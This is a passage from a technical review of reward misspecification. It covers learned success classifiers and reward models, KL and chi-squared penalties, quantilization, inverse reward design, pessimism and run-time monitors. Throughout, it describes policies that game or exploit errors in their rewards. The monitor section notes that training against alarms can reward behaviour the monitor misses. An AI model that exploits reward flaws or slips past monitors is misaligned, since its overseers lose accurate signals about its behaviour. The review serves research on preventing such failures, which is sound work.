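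The effect carried over to a real robot arm. The researchers tested the starting policy in 120 trials and, for each reward, divided another 120 trials among three policies trained on it. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials. Policies trained in simulation on Robometer's score did so in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.0% for those trained on the simulator's own record of success. The size of this 14.2-percentage-point difference is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points.

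Luo and colleagues also measured KL divergence from the starting policy. In policies trained with Robometer, wrong-drawer failures increased with divergence. But policies trained on rewards that caused no such increase diverged about as much, so divergence alone doesn't explain the harm. The starting policy already opened the wrong drawer in 14% of simulated runs, so training only had to make an existing mistake more common. KL divergence from the starting policy doesn't show how well Robometer's own training data covered that mistake. The researchers suggest that reward models need more training examples in which a robot performs the right action on the wrong object in the same scene.

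In *Robometer*, Liang and colleagues (2026) had reported much better results for the same reward model. They started from a robot policy that succeeded 20% of the time on each of two real tasks. Training with Robometer raised success to 85% on one task and 70% on the other, compared with 55% and 20% for an earlier reward model, RoboReward. They attribute RoboReward's lower figures to its tendency to give top scores to unrelated behaviour, such as picking up the wrong object. Each figure comes from only 20 trials. These results are consistent with the drawer results, because a reward model can score the likely mistakes reliably in one task but not in another.

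In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots from random policies on 40 tasks, with a model's score as the only reward, and judged success separately. Robots trained on scores from existing models, including GPT-5 and Robometer, succeeded on fewer than 10 tasks. The researchers report that policies learned to exploit errors in these models' perception. With scores from their own model, which they trained partly on deliberately flawed runs, robots succeeded on 24 tasks. A low success rate alone isn't evidence of gaming, however, because a reward can also fail by giving a random policy too little guidance.

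### When optimization did no harm

An error in the reward does harm only if it makes some bad behaviour score well compared with the alternatives. Luo and colleagues used this principle to predict, before training, what would happen in a second simulated task, in which a robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second position when the decoy was a similar red. They predicted that training would increase wrong-cube stacks only if the similar red decoy was in the second position.

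With the near-red decoy in the second position, wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69%. When the two cubes swapped places, wrong-cube stacks fell from 18% to zero and success rose to 88%. In a third arrangement, where the policy trained with both a near-red and a blue decoy, they also fell to zero and success rose to 84%. The reward model had the same flaws in all three arrangements, but in the last two, optimization pushed the policy away from the mistake.

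McKinney and colleagues found another harmless case in a smaller grid with a single goal cell. As the first policy trained longer, the learned reward eventually moved further from the true one, even on a measure that ignores differences in shaping and scale. But new policies trained on the learned reward did no worse. Pan and colleagues found a similar case with a hand-written proxy that rewarded the Riverraid plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. The true reward was the game score. Larger networks shot less but flew further, and earned more points by passing checkpoints.

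A lack of cheating can also mean that training achieved very little. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) studies a small simulated task in which an agent can cheat by blocking a camera. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced cheating in 91.5% of runs. When the reward came from a learned model of an overseer's approval, the best configuration produced no cheating, but the agent did the intended task in only 11.9% of runs. With a perfect overseer, it did the task in 99.9% of runs. The paper attributes the low figure to too little optimization, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that the learned reward was safe.

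### What a decisive experiment needs

The studies differ in what they can show about unlabelled behaviour.

| Study | Labels behind the reward | Independent score | Evidence about distance from the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | 5,500 comparisons, all early | True game reward | None measured |
| Ibarz and colleagues | Up to 6,800 comparisons, then frozen | Game score | None measured |
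| McKinney and colleagues, two-room grid | 2,500 comparisons | True reward | Map of the learned reward, including poorly covered cells |
| Gao and colleagues | Up to 90,000 comparisons | Gold model | KL divergence from the starting policy |
| Pan and colleagues | None | Hand-written true reward | Not applicable |
| Luo and colleagues, drawer | General-purpose model, frozen | Simulator state | KL divergence from the starting policy |

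McKinney and colleagues' grid comes closest, but it is a toy with 400 cells. A stronger experiment would use a realistic simulated task with a known true objective, and would train a success classifier on about as many labels as robot engineers use. *PAKT*, for instance, uses about 1,500 positive and 3,000 negative images per task. The simulator would supply the labels, so none would be wrong. The researchers would also train policies on the true objective with the same algorithm, to measure how far even a good policy has to move from the labelled examples.

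Experimenters would have to fix a measure of distance from the labelled region before training. Distance in the full simulator state to the nearest labelled state, with a cut-off chosen on held-out examples, is a better choice than KL divergence from the starting policy, which may already behave in ways nobody labelled. Distance inside the classifier's own network is also risky, because if the classifier can't detect a missing box, arrivals without the box would count as familiar.

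The researchers could then calculate how much of the gap between the policy's learned and true scores comes from unlabelled behaviour. Suppose a trained policy has an average learned score of 0.9 and an average true score of 0.5, a gap of 0.4. If 60% of its runs end outside the cut-off and are overrated by 0.6 on average, they contribute 0.36 of the gap. The other 40%, overrated by 0.1 on average, contribute 0.04. Unlabelled behaviour would then account for 90% of the gap. If most of the gap came from runs inside the cut-off, the explanation that the policy exploits unlabelled behaviour would be wrong for this task, however badly the policy performed.

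The researchers could test whether missing labels caused the misclassification by adding 200 correct labels from the region the policy moved into and, in a separate copy of the experiment, 200 from near the original examples. They would then refit the classifier in each copy and check how it classifies the exploited behaviour. If missing labels were the cause, the labels from the new region should correct the error and the others mostly shouldn't. If neither set corrects it, the classifier might lack information it needs, such as whether the robot still has its box.

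Retraining has to come after this check. A policy that loses one overrated behaviour may learn another, so a low true score after retraining wouldn't show that the new labels had failed. The researchers would need to measure the distance again to see whether the policy had moved to a different unlabelled region. They would also need to train until the learned score stopped rising, since a policy that has barely improved may not have had time to learn an exploit.

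## Keeping the policy close to known behaviour

The delivery robot ended up on a worthless route because training could pick any of the 1,000. One family of safeguards restricts that choice, regardless of score. These safeguards compare the trained policy with a reference policy, such as a model of human driving or a chatbot before preference training, and penalize or prevent large departures from it.

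Suppose the delivery robot has a reference policy that splits 99% of its runs equally among the 100 covered routes and the other 1% equally among the 900 uncovered ones. Each covered route then gets 0.99% of the runs and each uncovered route about 0.001%. The average true value is 0.5. Copying this policy would be safe, but the robot would hardly ever take the best route, so a safeguard has to let the robot improve on the reference policy.

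### Two penalties

The usual method subtracts a penalty from the learned score. In chatbot training this is the KL divergence between the new policy's actions and the reference policy's, averaged over the states that the new policy visits. With $\hat R$ for the learned reward and $\pi_0$ for the reference policy, training maximizes

$$J(\pi, \hat R) \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid s)\bigr)\bigr],$$

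where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. An alternative is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence between the two occupancy measures,

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi \| \mu_{\pi_0}) = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)} - 1.$$

KL and χ² divergence both use the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference policy. KL averages the logarithm of this ratio over the actions the new policy takes, while χ² averages the ratio itself over the same actions and subtracts 1.

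If a robot always takes one covered route, that route becomes about 101 times as likely as before. For an uncovered route, the ratio is 90,000. The KL penalties are 4.6 and 11.4 nats (the unit of KL when it uses natural logarithms), so the penalty for the uncovered route is about 2.5 times as large. The χ² penalties are 100 and 89,999, so the penalty for the uncovered route is about 900 times as large.

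Simplified scores make it easier to see what this does to training. One of the 900 uncovered routes scores 3.2 and the rest score 0. The best covered route scores 1, and the ordinary covered routes score 0.5. Each row below describes the policy with the highest score after the penalty.

| Penalty | Strength $\lambda$ | Runs on best covered route | Runs on overrated route | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
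| KL | 0.5 | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.51 |
| KL | 0.3 | 4.7% | 8% | 0.48 |
| KL | 0.2 | 1.3% | 88% | 0.07 |
| χ² | 0.1 | 3.5% | 0.02% | 0.52 |
| χ² | 0.01 | 26% | 0.2% | 0.63 |
| χ² | 0.0025 | 99% | 0.6% | 0.99 |
| χ² | 0.00001 | 0% | 100% | 0 |

No strength of KL penalty gets the average above about 0.51, because a penalty weak enough for the robot to favour the best covered route also lets the overrated route take most of the probability. Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each route's reference probability by a factor proportional to $e^{\text{score}/\lambda}$. At $\lambda = 0.2$, a lead of 2.2 points multiplies the overrated route's odds by about 60,000, and that route was only 891 times less likely under the reference policy. Under a χ² penalty, the factor rises linearly with the score, so the same lead raises the odds far less.

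*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, a KL penalty can let an action become about $e^{R_{\max}/\lambda}$ times as likely, whereas a χ² penalty limits the increase to a factor of roughly $1 + R_{\max}/\lambda$.

The simplified example makes χ² look better than it is. With random errors on all 1,000 routes, as in the original, the best χ² setting reaches an average of about 0.65 and the best KL setting stays barely above 0.5. The designer would also have to find a good setting without knowing any true values.

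### Hard limits

A support constraint forbids any behaviour outside a set of known behaviours. If that set is the covered region, the delivery robot takes the best covered route and earns 1. If the set is everything the reference policy ever does, the constraint rules out none of the 1,000 routes, because the reference policy occasionally takes each of them.

Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in *Quantilizers* (2016), limits how much more likely any behaviour can become. A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's behaviour by score and samples at random from the top fraction, say 10%. No behaviour can then become more than ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy. Uncovered routes made up 1% of the reference policy's runs, so they make up at most 10% of the new policy's, however wrong their scores are. The same reasoning applies to damage that nobody thought to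 specify, so the quantilizer causes at most ten times as much on average as the reference policy.

With the original random scores, sampling from the top 10% would put about 2.6% of runs on uncovered routes and raise the average true value only from 0.50 to 0.54. Sampling from the top 1% would raise it to about 0.84, but the guarantee would no longer limit how often the robot takes uncovered routes, since they could in principle fill the whole 1%. At 0.1%, the robot would take only uncovered routes.

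### A lower bound on true improvement

These calculations don't use any relationship between the score and the true objective. Laidlaw and colleagues do, requiring a positive correlation $r$ between a proxy and the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy, so a mediocre policy that still beats the reference doesn't count.

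Their theorem limits how far the true reward can fall. Write $R$ for the true reward, $\hat R$ for the proxy, and $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\hat R}$ for their standard deviations under the reference policy. For any policy that stays within what the reference policy sometimes does,

$$\frac{J(\pi,R) - J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\hat R) - J(\pi_0,\hat R)}{\sigma_{\hat R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\pi_0})}\right).$$

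The proof starts by rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. Subtracting $r$ times the true reward from the proxy leaves the part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with the true reward, which has variance $1-r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving away from the reference policy can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation under that policy times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. So at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ of the gain in proxy reward comes from the uncorrelated part. Subtracting this bound from the gain and dividing by $r$ gives a lower bound on the gain in true reward.

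In the original delivery example, $r$ is about 0.45. A robot that always takes the overrated route gains 17 standard deviations of proxy reward, but the term for spurious gain is 268, so the bound is about −560. Someone maximizing the bound would reject that policy, but would also reject always taking the best covered route, for which the bound is −13 even though the true reward rises by 7 standard deviations. The bound is positive only for small shifts away from the reference policy.

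The reference policy itself has a bound of zero, so maximizing the bound can't produce a policy worse than the reference, but it may not produce a better one either. Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments in which some policy improves on the reference in both rewards but no policy has a bound above zero. Using the theorem to set the penalty's strength also requires $r$, which nobody can measure without some access to the true reward.

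### Similar actions, different places

The theorem concerns occupancy measures, whereas the usual KL penalty compares actions state by state. Suppose a robot works in a corridor with a one-way door to a yard. At each step, the reference policy goes through the door with probability 0.1%, and the new policy with probability 1%. Their actions at any one step are almost identical, with a χ² divergence of 0.08. But over runs of 100 steps, the robot spends about 5% of its time in the yard under the reference policy and about 37% under the new one, and the χ² divergence between the places the two policies visit is 2.2.

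Laidlaw and colleagues simulated blood-glucose control with a proxy that puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy whose actions stayed close to the reference policy's gave slightly less insulin each time, and the simulated patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. They prove that no penalty in a broad class of divergences between actions, including KL and χ², can prevent this in every environment.

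For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, penalizing actions is equivalent to penalizing occupancy, because only one sequence of words leads to each partial answer. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to differ as developers train language models over longer conversations and with tools.

Occupancy is harder to penalize because nobody can write down how often a policy will visit each state. The algorithm therefore trains a second network to tell the new policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. It uses the network's confidence to estimate the ratio between the two policies' occupancies, then subtracts a corresponding amount from the reward. Like other classifiers, this network can miss a dropped box if its inputs record only the robot's position.

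### Four test settings

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations that Pan and colleagues had used. They also tested them on a chatbot, with a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot |
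|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| Proxy, χ² on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | Same as on actions |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | Not tried |

Training without a penalty made every policy much worse than the reference, whereas training with any of the penalties made it slightly worse at most. Penalizing occupancy instead of actions made the most difference in the glucose task, where penalties on actions gave no improvement and the χ² penalty on occupancy closed about 86% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward. In the pandemic task, the same penalty closed only 11% of the gap.

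The evidence for penalizing occupancy is stronger than the evidence for using χ². In the pandemic task, a KL penalty on the states visited had the best result, −10.24. In the chatbot task, χ² beat KL by 0.13, less than the spread of KL's results between seeds. Each figure also comes from the best-performing strength for that penalty, which a designer couldn't have identified without the true reward. However, Laidlaw and colleagues report that occupancy penalties and χ² penalties worked over a wider range of strengths.

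Three of these four proxies were hand-written, so the results provide little evidence about sparse labels. They show that keeping a trained policy near a sensible reference policy limits the damage from a bad specification of any kind.

### χ² with preference data

Huang and colleagues use a χ² penalty when training on preference labels. Their method, χPO, changes one line of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model and has a built-in KL penalty. The change replaces that penalty with the sum of the KL divergence and half the χ² divergence.

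Suppose a learned reward has a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$ on the reference policy's behaviour. Its average error on another policy's behaviour is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$. Because a penalty of $\lambda\chi^2$ eventually grows faster than this bound, the reward minus the penalty can overestimate a policy by at most $\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2/4\lambda$, however far the policy has moved from the reference. A KL penalty gives no such limit, because KL can stay small while the ratios between the two policies' probabilities become enormous. χPO, like the pessimistic algorithms mentioned earlier, therefore needs good coverage only of the policy one hopes to match, while DPO has no such guarantee.

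Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a few actions. The reference policy takes a safe action, worth 0.5, half of the time. It takes each of two rare actions with probability $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. One rare action is worth 1, and the other is worth 0, as is every remaining action. There is a roughly 13% chance that neither rare action appears in the data, and the learned reward may then swap their values. If it does, with $n = 1{,}000$ and a penalty strength of 0.05, the KL penalty produces a policy that takes the worthless rare action 96% of the time, while the combined penalty at the same strength produces one that takes the safe action 99% of the time.

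That comparison slightly understates how well KL can work. At the best KL strength, the policy would choose the safe action 94% of the time here. Huang and colleagues give a more complex example in which no strength works well for DPO.

They also trained a one-billion-parameter language model to summarize posts, and had GPT-4o compare its summaries with a baseline's. At a standard penalty strength of 0.05 and one pass through the data, χPO won 56.5% of comparisons and DPO won 55.8%, which is no real difference. After four passes, χPO won 48.0% and DPO won 38.0%. At a strength of 0.005 and four passes, χPO still won 51.6%, but DPO won only 0.5%. The same setting gives a stronger penalty in χPO, so part of this gap comes from the choice of scale. The two methods' best results were about equal, so the practical benefit of χPO in this experiment was that it better tolerated a badly chosen setting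 or too much training.

### Rare, enormous errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what happens when the learned reward has extremely large errors on a few behaviours. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. The paper proves that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy earns arbitrarily high reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from it.

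Suppose, as in the earlier discussion of large errors, that the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^3$. A robot could behave exactly like the reference policy except in 1% of its runs, when it chooses a behaviour with an error above 1,000. Its average score would rise by at least about 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. If it did this in one run in 100,000, with errors above a million, the score would rise by just as much and the divergence would fall to 0.0003 nats. The true value would hardly change, because the robot would almost always do what it did before. "Catastrophic" here means that the score rises hugely during training with no real improvement in the true value. This doesn't work with normally distributed errors, because producing an error of 1,000 standard deviations in 1% of runs would require a KL divergence of about 5,000 nats.

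χ² holds up better. The policy that cheats once in 100,000 runs has a χ² divergence of about 100 million. By the Cauchy–Schwarz argument above, the average score can't rise by more than its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so the penalty works whenever that standard deviation is finite. It fails for even heavier tails, such as $1/x^{1.5}$.

Very selective quantilization also fails when errors in the score are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues consider an optimizer that accepts any behaviour scoring above a threshold. If the errors are independent of the true value and have a much heavier tail, raising the threshold far enough returns the average true value of accepted behaviours to what it was without selection, because almost all of them passed the threshold through error.

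By contrast, relaxing a KL penalty can raise the true value without limit if the true value has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. Independence is a strong assumption. The KL penalty failed for the delivery robot even though its errors are normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed. Those errors aren't independent of the true value, because they are ten times larger on uncovered routes, which are also the worthless ones. Kwa and colleagues think real reward models probably violate independence too.

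On balance, the scores from two open reward models for chatbots looked light-tailed. Scores of 16,000 answers from a chatbot were roughly normal. A search found word sequences with unusually high scores, but using the best one in 1% of answers would add about 13 nats of KL divergence from the original policy for a gain of a few hundredths of a point. The evidence from random word sequences was less clear for one of the models. A success classifier can't have a heavy upper tail, because its output can't exceed 1.

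### When the labels came from somewhere else

All of these methods measure distance from a reference policy. This is also distance from the labelled behaviour only if people labelled what the reference policy did. Huang and colleagues assume that both answers in every comparison come from the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a learned reward is a good proxy, in their sense, if it has a small average squared error over the situations the reference policy visits. One can expect a small error if the training data came from those visits.

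If the labels and the reference policy come from different sources, the penalty can push the trained policy away from the labelled behaviour. Suppose the delivery robot's reference policy is an old controller that spends 99% of its runs on the 900 uncovered routes. Always taking the same uncovered route now costs 6.8 nats, while always taking the same covered route costs 9.2, so the penalty favours the uncovered routes.

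The robot arm in Luo and colleagues' drawer experiment had a milder version of this problem, because its starting policy already opened the wrong drawer in 14% of simulated runs. A policy could open the wrong drawer every time, in the same ways as the starting policy, with a divergence of about 2 nats. That is less than half the divergence needed to always take the best covered delivery route. A penalty strong enough to prevent this would probably also prevent most improvement. A poor reference policy is a problem even when people have labelled it thoroughly, because good behaviour is far from it. It may be better to use the reference policy to repair the reward, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do.

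In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measure closeness to the labelled data directly. Their reward model for a chatbot has two outputs. One scores the answer, and the other predicts the next word, based on the answers the reward model was trained on. If the chatbot produces a word to which the second output gives zero probability, training assigns that choice the lowest possible value. Other words keep their ordinary values as long as the chatbot uses only words with a nonzero probability. A language model almost never gives a word a probability of exactly zero, so in practice someone has to choose a cut-off.

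To check whether support predicts accuracy, the researchers collected answers produced during training and compared the reward model's preferences with those of a larger gold model. The preferences matched on 75.9% of comparisons involving supported answers, but on only 58.1% of those involving unsupported ones. Guessing would match 50% of the time. Unsupported answers became more common during training, so they may also have been harder to judge for other reasons.

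With proxy models of three sizes, the chatbot's gold score rose along with its proxy score under this method. Under most of the alternatives Dai and colleagues tried, including KL penalties and groups of reward models, the gold score rose and then fell, as usual. The method also avoided overoptimization at larger KL divergences than the KL penalty could. They conclude that the region within a fixed distance of the starting policy doesn't match the region where the reward model is reliable. A penalty strong enough to keep the policy out of every unreliable region also rules out a lot of behaviour that the reward model could have scored correctly.

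The convergence theorem guarantees convergence to the supported policy with the highest learned reward. Errors in that reward remain within the supported region, and at 75.9% agreement there are many of them. In the main experiments, the labels came from a gold model, and the proxies used 30,000 examples, many more than a typical refinement uses.

### Monitors and fallbacks

A trained policy can still encounter unfamiliar situations after deployment. A run-time monitor checks each state as the robot works, and if the state differs too much from known states, it hands control to a fallback, such as stopping, calling a person or switching to the reference policy. The monitor only has to detect behaviour that nobody has checked, so it doesn't need a way to evaluate whether that behaviour is good.

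The main drawback is false alarms. Suppose 1% of a robot's runs are unfamiliar, and the monitor catches 90% of those but also interrupts 5% of the familiar ones. In 1,000 runs it stops 9 unfamiliar ones and about 50 familiar ones. If each needless stop loses a delivery worth 0.5, the monitor is worthwhile only if an unfamiliar run does at least 2.75 more damage than the fallback would. That may be true of a collision, but not of a late parcel. Checking every step interrupts more familiar runs. With a 1% false-alarm rate per step, 63% of familiar 100-step runs would trigger at least one alarm.

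A monitor also can't fix a policy that exploits its specification most of the time. If 90% of the robot's runs take the overrated route, a good monitor hands control to the fallback in most of them, so the owner has in effect deployed the fallback. Training the policy to avoid alarms would reduce the handovers, but it would also reward strange behaviour that the monitor misses, so the monitor would become another specification with gaps.

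The evidence that such detectors work is indirect. Dai and colleagues' next-word model separated answers on which the reward model was fairly accurate from answers on which it was little better than chance, and Laidlaw and colleagues' second network estimated the ratio of visits well enough to improve training. Both groups used their detectors to shape a policy in simulation or on synthetic labels. Neither tested whether a detector could stop a deployed system in time, how often it would stop one needlessly, or whether the fallback could handle the situation in which it took over. For example, a robot whose fallback is to stop could be left standing in the middle of a road.

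## Making the specification cautious about unfamiliar behaviour

Penalties, limits and monitors leave the faulty scores in place. The delivery robot's overrated route still scores 3.2, and the safeguard only stops the robot from taking it too often. Other safeguards change the score, so that behaviour far from the labels scores low or counts as unknown. Designers can do this without knowing what the unfamiliar behaviour is worth, but they need a way to tell when the labels no longer determine a behaviour's worth.

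### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, whereas designers normally treat it as the definition of the task. A designer writes a reward with certain environments in mind and checks that it produces good behaviour there, so the reward is much stronger evidence of what they wanted in those environments than of what they would want elsewhere.

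Their model describes a run by its feature totals, such as the number of grass cells crossed, and a reward by a list of weights $w$, one per feature. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average feature totals of the runs that the written reward $\tilde w$ produces in the training environment $\tilde M$. The probability that $w$ is the true reward is then

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi}}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w),$$

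where $P(w)$ is the probability before anyone sees the written reward, and $\beta$ is larger for designers who write better rewards. The numerator is large if $w$ rates the resulting behaviour highly. $\tilde Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have written, so $w$ becomes more probable only if it rates this behaviour well compared with the alternatives.

In an invented example, a robot in training can reach its target over six cells of dirt or four cells of grass. Each dirt cell has a reward of −1. We don't know whether the reward for a grass cell is −1 or −3. The training map contains no lava, and we don't know whether the reward for a lava cell is −10 or +10. The designer can write either of two reward functions, and picks the one that sends the robot over the dirt.

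With $\beta = 1$, a designer who values grass at −3 would choose the dirt route 99.8% of the time, because the dirt route is worth −6 and the grass route −12. A designer who values grass at −1 would choose the dirt route only 12% of the time, because the grass route is then worth −4.

| True weight on grass | True weight on lava | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −10 | 25% | 45% |
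| −3 | +10 | 25% | 45% |
| −1 | −10 | 25% | 5% |
| −1 | +10 | 25% | 5% |

The robot is now fairly sure that the designer dislikes grass, but its estimate of how the designer feels about lava hasn't changed. The written reward may well assign a value to lava, but that value isn't evidence of what the designer wants, since any other value would have led to the same behaviour in training.

Suppose the robot works on a map where the short route crosses three dirt cells and one lava cell, and a detour crosses eight dirt cells. Averaged over the four candidates, the short route is worth −3 and the detour −8, so a robot that maximizes the average drives through the lava even though the candidates disagree about its value. Under the worst candidate, the short route is worth −13 and the detour is still worth −8. A risk-averse planner compares these worst cases and takes the detour.

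### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a gridworld called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. They counted how often two robots touched lava. One robot took the written reward literally. The other sampled reward weights from the posterior (the updated probabilities) and planned for the worst of them.

When the robots' inputs included a lava indicator, the cautious robot touched lava less often than the literal one. It also did better in a version with two sensors that agreed in training but disagreed about lava, which registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The written reward could have relied on either sensor, so the cautious robot headed for a target that both detected.

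A robot is unlikely to have a lava indicator if nobody foresaw lava as a hazard, and the harder versions did not include one. Instead, each cell produced 50 noisy numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain. In one version, the researchers fitted a linear reward directly to these numbers, using 1,000 samples of grass, dirt and target. The cautious robot still avoided lava, because rewards that penalised lava's unusual numbers fitted the training behaviour as well as rewards that did not.

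In the other version, a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on its output. Every method did much worse. The classifier was fairly likely to misclassify at least one lava cell as target, and the cautious robot couldn't recover the lost distinction because it reasoned about terrain that had already been sorted. This version is closest to how robot engineers use success classifiers.

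The method also requires at least one candidate reward to be close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no linear reward would describe what the designer wanted. They also assume that designers make random mistakes, but real designers may keep forgetting the same kind of thing.

### Worst cases need a reference point

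Adding a constant to every run's score under one candidate reward doesn't change which run is best under that candidate, but using different constants for different candidates can change which run has the best worst case. In the lava example, suppose we measure every reward relative to the short route. That route now scores 0 under all four candidates, while the detour scores +5 if lava is bad and −15 if lava is good. The detour now has the lower worst-case score, so the same cautious robot drives through the lava.

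Someone has to choose what counts as zero reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried the robot's starting position, the average features seen in training, and a baseline computed from all possible runs. The training average worked best, probably because the test maps usually still allowed a run much like those in training. An uncertain robot falls back on familiar behaviour with this baseline, but tends to stay where it is when the starting position is zero.

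They also found that taking the worst case separately at each step worked much better than taking it once for the whole run. Their planner had only a limited sample of weights. To avoid every dangerous terrain, whole-run planning needed a single set of weights in that sample that penalised them all, while step-by-step planning could use a different set for each terrain.

### Queries in batches

In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) replace the single written reward with a series of queries in which the designer picks the best of a few candidate rewards. Because the candidates can lead to different suboptimal behaviours, the designer's answers reveal preferences that the best behaviour alone wouldn't. But all the queries concern one training environment, so they can't determine how much weight the reward should give to anything missing from it.

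*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) groups the environments a robot encounters during deployment into batches. For each query, a person picks the best candidate for each environment in the batch, and the updated probabilities carry over to the next batch. Meanwhile, the robot plans cautiously, using either the lowest reward in a sample or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

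In a 12-by-12 gridworld with five environments per batch, the method found the true reward after six queries, or 30 answers. When each new batch introduced features that earlier ones lacked, it took about 40. A program that knew the true reward gave the answers, so we can't tell how well a person would compare reward functions.

While the true reward was still uncertain, the cautious planner took much safer routes and collected much less reward. It stopped losing reward at about the time an ordinary planner also began to behave optimally, when caution was no longer needed. Liampas describes an extreme form of caution, "blindness to success", where a robot ignores its goal and stays somewhere safe. A large penalty on variance can even make the robot choose a harmful action. If the variance is multiplied by 100, one of the settings he tried, an action certain to be worth −5 beats one worth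 1 on average with a variance of 1, because the uncertain action scores −99.

### Pessimism and what it guarantees

Inverse reward design with risk-averse planning is one form of pessimism, which means scoring behaviour by a low estimate where the data leave its value uncertain. In general, let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of rewards that still fit the data. Pessimism chooses the policy

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \min_{R \in \mathcal{R}} J(\pi, R).$$

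If the true reward $R^*$ is in the set, then for any other policy $\pi$,

$$J(\hat\pi, R^*) \;\ge\; \min_{R} J(\hat\pi, R) \;\ge\; \min_{R} J(\pi, R) \;=\; J(\pi, R^*) - u(\pi),$$

where $u(\pi)$ is how far the worst reward in the set undervalues $\pi$. The first inequality holds because the worst case can't be better than the truth, and the next because $\hat\pi$ has the best worst case. So the chosen policy can fall short of $\pi$ by at most the uncertainty about $\pi$. Uncertainty about all the strange policies that training might have found doesn't enter the bound, which is why pessimistic algorithms need the data to cover only a good policy.

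The result depends heavily on the choice of $\mathcal{R}$. If $\mathcal{R}$ contains every function that agrees with the labels, the worst case for any unlabelled behaviour is very bad, and the robot can only do what people have labelled. If $\mathcal{R}$ is too narrow, it may exclude the true function, and then the guarantee no longer holds.

For the delivery robot, the simplest version subtracts $k$ standard deviations from each route's score. The best covered route then scores about $1 - 0.1k$, and the highest-scoring uncovered route about $3.2 - k$. The covered route scores higher only if $k$ exceeds about 2.4. If the designer underestimates the uncertainty on uncovered routes by half, taking the standard deviation to be 0.5, the uncovered route scores $3.2 - 0.5k$ and $k$ has to exceed 5.5.

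| $k$ | Picks an uncovered route, uncertainty known | Picks an uncovered route, uncertainty underestimated by half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost always | Almost always |
| 2.4 | 51% | Almost always |
| 3 | 10% | Almost always |
| 4 | 0.2% | 98% |
| 5.5 | Almost never | 47% |
| 7 | Almost never | 7% |

At the break-even points the choice is close to a coin toss, so a designer would want a margin above them. Setting $k = 3$ mostly solves the problem if the designer has measured the uncertainty correctly, but achieves nothing if they have underestimated it by half. Estimating how wrong a score might be is probably easier than finding out what unfamiliar behaviour is worth, but the designer still has to make that estimate where there are no labels.

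### Ensembles and the errors their members share

The most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty is to train several reward models with different random seeds and measure how much they disagree. Zhang, Ton and colleagues describe the usual penalty for uncertainty in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. An answer's score is the average of the models' rewards minus a multiple of their variance.

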